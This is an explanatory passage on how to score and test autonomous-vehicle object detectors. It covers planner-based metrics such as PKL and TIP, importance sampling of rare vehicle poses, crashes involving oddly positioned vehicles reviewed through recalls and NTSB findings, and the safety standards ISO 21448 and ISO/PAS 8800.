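$\mathcal A$ is the set of road users, $c$ the cost and $f$ a function that increases with the gradient. In one example, two predicted paths for an oncoming vehicle are equally inaccurate, but one leads into the ego vehicle's path. Its gradient is 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the true path and 0.21 for the harmless prediction. With a weight of $1 + \max(0,\ 0.90-0.57) = 1.33$, the dangerous prediction counts a third more. (The paper gives the difference as 25%, which is how much less the harmless one counts.)

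For detection, the score uses a stricter rule for a correct box. A box that normally has to lie within 2 metres of the real car has to lie within 1 metre when the gradient is 1. An open-source detector scored worse under this rule, so some of its errors involved objects that affect the plan.

For detection, the collision penalty in the printed cost function depends only on the road user closest to the ego vehicle at each moment. This is a weakness in the case of the stopped car 25 metres ahead, because its gradient is zero if a pedestrian is standing on the pavement 3 metres away. Ivanovic and Pavone note that the closest road users usually have no influence on the plan.

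### What the wrong plan costs

PKL can penalise a harmless detection error more than a dangerous one, because it measures how much the error changes the vehicle's plan. In an example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), PKL would penalise an error that causes a wide detour around a non-existent traffic cone more than one that makes the vehicle swerve slightly and hit a real cone.

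Their score, TIP, uses the planner's utilities, the numbers by which it ranks possible actions. Let $a^*$ be the best action in the true scene $p$ and $a$ any alternative. The planner's preference for $a^*$ in a scene is the difference in expected utility, and TIP is the largest drop in this preference when the planner receives the detected scene $q$ instead:

$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Big\{\big[EU(q,a^*) - EU(q,a)\big] - \big[EU(p,a^*) - EU(p,a)\big]\Big\}.$$

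Suppose that continuing along a clear road has a utility of 0, braking hard −5 and a collision −100. The last column of the table shows how much worse the chosen action is in the true scene, and isn't part of TIP.

| Error | Preference with correct boxes | Preference with the error | TIP | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the car off the road | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses the stopped car in the lane | 95 | −5 | −100 | 95 |
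| Reports a car in an empty lane | 5 | −95 | −100 | 5 |

TIP gives the missed car and the false alarm the same score, although the first causes a collision and the second only unnecessary braking. A tester who wants to rank failures by harm should therefore calculate the real loss as well. TIP is more useful during a search because it can detect an error that has weakened the planner's preference but not yet changed its choice. The real loss stays at zero until the choice changes, so it cannot guide the search before then.

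In a test with a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, Li and Yang removed a stationary car from the detections at different distances. For a planner with gentle braking and a stopping distance of about 30 metres, TIP rated the miss at 30 metres as the worst. At 20 or 25 metres, the vehicle would have hit the car even with a correct detection. PKL and a score that weights errors by distance both rated closer misses as worse throughout. The distance-based score also treated a car behind the vehicle the same as one in front.

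Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes on which TIP differed from another score. The drivers' judgments matched TIP in 82% of the cases where it differed from NDS, but only 61% of those where it differed from PKL. The choice of score also affects when to stop training a detector, since NDS tended to keep rising over 15 rounds of training, while TIP and PKL barely improved after the seventh.

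### When the planner is at fault

Any score based on a planner inherits the planner's faults. If a planner wouldn't brake for a stopped car even with a correct box, missing the car doesn't change the plan, and PKL is zero. This is a practical concern because *ReactBench-AD* found driving models that hardly reacted to inserted obstacles.

Li and Yang reply that dependence on the planner isn't necessarily a drawback, provided that developers first verify the planner in simulation or on the road. They add that testers should compare only scores from the same planner. This is a good answer for a company testing its own vehicle, since the detector will work with that vehicle's planner and the same error may be harmless with one planner and dangerous with another. It doesn't help anyone who wants to rank detectors for general use.

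A tester can catch the worst cases by first running the planner with the correct boxes. If the planner still hits the car, the failure is in planning, and the scene can't be used to score the detector. It also helps to compare the result with the required deceleration, because that doesn't depend on any planner.

| Score | Information needed besides the boxes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required deceleration | Speeds, reaction time | Doesn't account for lanes |
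| Safety zone | Speeds, braking limits | Hard boundary |
| NDS with coverage and distance | Correct 3D boxes for a whole test set | Rates detectors, not single images |
| PKL | Map, two seconds of detections, planner | Measures change, not harm |
| Planning-aware weighting | Map, cost function | Gives distant hazards too little weight |
| TIP | Planner with utilities | Same score for a miss and a false alarm |

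None of these scores fully accounts for how long an error lasts in a static scene. Sadeghi and colleagues accounted for duration by averaging NDS with a penalty for the longest unbroken run of misses. Rendering the approach to the failing pose would supply the frames needed for such a score.

### How often does the pose occur?

Exposure is how often the ego vehicle meets a given situation. It connects a failure in one image to a rate on the road:

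$$\text{collisions per hour} = \lambda \; P(\text{pose}) \; P(\text{miss}\mid\text{pose}) \; P(\text{collision}\mid\text{miss}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of cars that the vehicle passes per hour. Suppose it passes 200 parked cars an hour, 1 in 1,000 of them is badly parked, and the detector misses 20% of those. The vehicle then misses a badly parked car every 25 hours. If 1 in 1,000 of these misses leads to a collision, there is one collision every 25,000 hours.

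A gradient search supplies none of these numbers, because it looks for failing poses regardless of how often they occur.

Recordings of ordinary traffic (naturalistic data) can provide $P(\text{pose})$, but the usual research datasets are too small for rare poses. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 5.6 hours in total. A pose that never appears in it could still occur about once every two hours. The recordings also come only from Boston and Singapore, and people may park differently elsewhere.

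A company with a fleet has far more data, but if the detector under test labeled its logs, the labels will omit the cars that the detector misses, and the failing pose will look rarer than it is. People or a different sensor should label at least a sample of the logs.

Once the distribution of poses is known, importance sampling can estimate the failure rate with fewer images. The tester draws poses from a distribution $r$ that produces many difficult cases, then weights each result by how much more or less often the pose occurs in real traffic:

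$$\hat P(\text{miss}) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(q_i)}{r(q_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{miss at } q_i].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of poses in real traffic and $q_i$ is a sampled pose. If the detector never misses a normally parked car, the true miss rate with the numbers above is $0.001 \times 0.2$, or 1 in 5,000. A tester who drew 10,000 scenes from real traffic would expect two misses and have a 14% chance of seeing none.

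Now the tester puts a badly parked car in half of the 10,000 scenes. The detector misses about 1,000 of these 5,000 cars. Each miss gets a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, so the estimate is $1{,}000 \times 0.002 / 10{,}000 = 0.0002$, which is correct. Its relative standard error is about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million scenes for the same accuracy.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the traffic data. If the data suggest that 1 in 1,000 cars is badly parked but the real figure is 1 in 500, the true rate is twice the estimate, and testing more images will not reveal the mistake. Ding and colleagues note that more simulation reduces sampling uncertainty, while only a better model of traffic reduces modelling uncertainty. They cite work that applies importance sampling to traffic models built from Bayesian networks.

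The distribution $r$ must also include every kind of pose that can fail. If the tester renders only badly parked cars, the estimate misses all failures among normally parked ones. Results from a gradient search can't go directly into the formula, because nobody knows how likely the search is to reach each pose. But they can help to design $r$. A tester could draw half of the scenes from around the failing poses and half from ordinary traffic, then calculate the weights from that mixture.

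### Crashes involving vehicles in unusual positions

Official records show that a vehicle's position or orientation can contribute to a crash, but the detector isn't always the component that fails.

In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Waymo recalled the software of 444 vehicles in February 2024. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because of the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the pickup and the tow truck.

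Orientation matters a lot for predicting where a vehicle will go. Suppose software assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces, but the vehicle is being towed at 10 m/s while turned 10 degrees away from its direction of travel. After two seconds, the predicted position is 3.5 metres too far to one side. This error would occur even if the detector drew a perfect box around the vehicle, and a test on a static scene could not reveal it.

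Cruise, then a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, recalled the software of 300 vehicles in April 2023 for a similar reason. One of its vehicles had run into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the software based its prediction on the front section of the bus, which was out of view, while the rear section was braking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in Florida in which a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, struck the side of a trailer crossing the road. In the 2016 crash near Williston, the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one. In the 2019 crash in Delray Beach, it reported that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck. Automatic emergency braking did not activate in either crash.

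| Crash | Position of the other vehicle | What failed in the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Trailer side-on across the road | Detection, outside the system's design |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Trailer side-on across the road | Detection and tracking |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Articulated bus with its front hidden | Prediction |
| Phoenix, 2023 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Prediction |

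The NTSB also blamed the truck drivers for failing to yield and the Tesla drivers for relying too heavily on the automation. The Delray Beach car was travelling at about 111 km/h and would have needed about 95 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s². One missed frame close to the trailer would therefore have made no difference.

The trailer crashes come closest to the failures that a pose search looks for, but a side-on trailer isn't a rare pose, since trucks cross roads at junctions every day. The pose was dangerous because the system had been built mainly to deal with vehicles ahead travelling in the same direction. Testers should therefore include common poses that a detector's designers neglected, as well as strange ones. None of the four reports contains evidence that a slight change of pose, like the one in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, caused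 a crash.

### Evidence for a safety case

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, such as a working detector missing a crookedly parked car. In the standard's terms, the detector's weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are a triggering condition. Faults such as a loose camera cable fall under a different standard, ISO 26262.

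The standard divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Development should make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and find as many of the unknown ones as is reasonable. A pose search helps with the second task, because it can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one. A developer could use the result as follows:

1. Record the pose as a possible triggering condition, with the distance, light and car model.
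2. Check whether the failure persists in another renderer or in photographs, and for how many frames of an approach.
3. Estimate the harm for the range of speeds allowed on that kind of road.
4. Retrain the detector, add another sensor or restrict where the vehicle may drive.
5. Run a new search, then estimate the remaining risk using the exposure data.

The last step is to compare the estimate with an acceptance criterion, a limit on the remaining risk that the developer has to justify. If the limit were one collision of this kind per million hours, the invented rate of one per 25,000 hours would be 40 times too high. Showing by driving alone that the system meets the limit would take about three million hours without such a collision.

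ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI components in road vehicles. Such a specification needs less international agreement than a full standard. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and present an assurance argument, which is a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

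A detector might be required to find any car within 40 metres that is at least half visible, whatever its heading. If the renderer is accurate enough, a single failing scene shows that the detector does not meet this requirement. The scene may also point to a gap in the training data, such as too few cars at that angle. A search that finds no failure is only weak evidence that the detector meets the requirement, so the developer should report the search bounds, the number of starting points and the number of images alongside the result.
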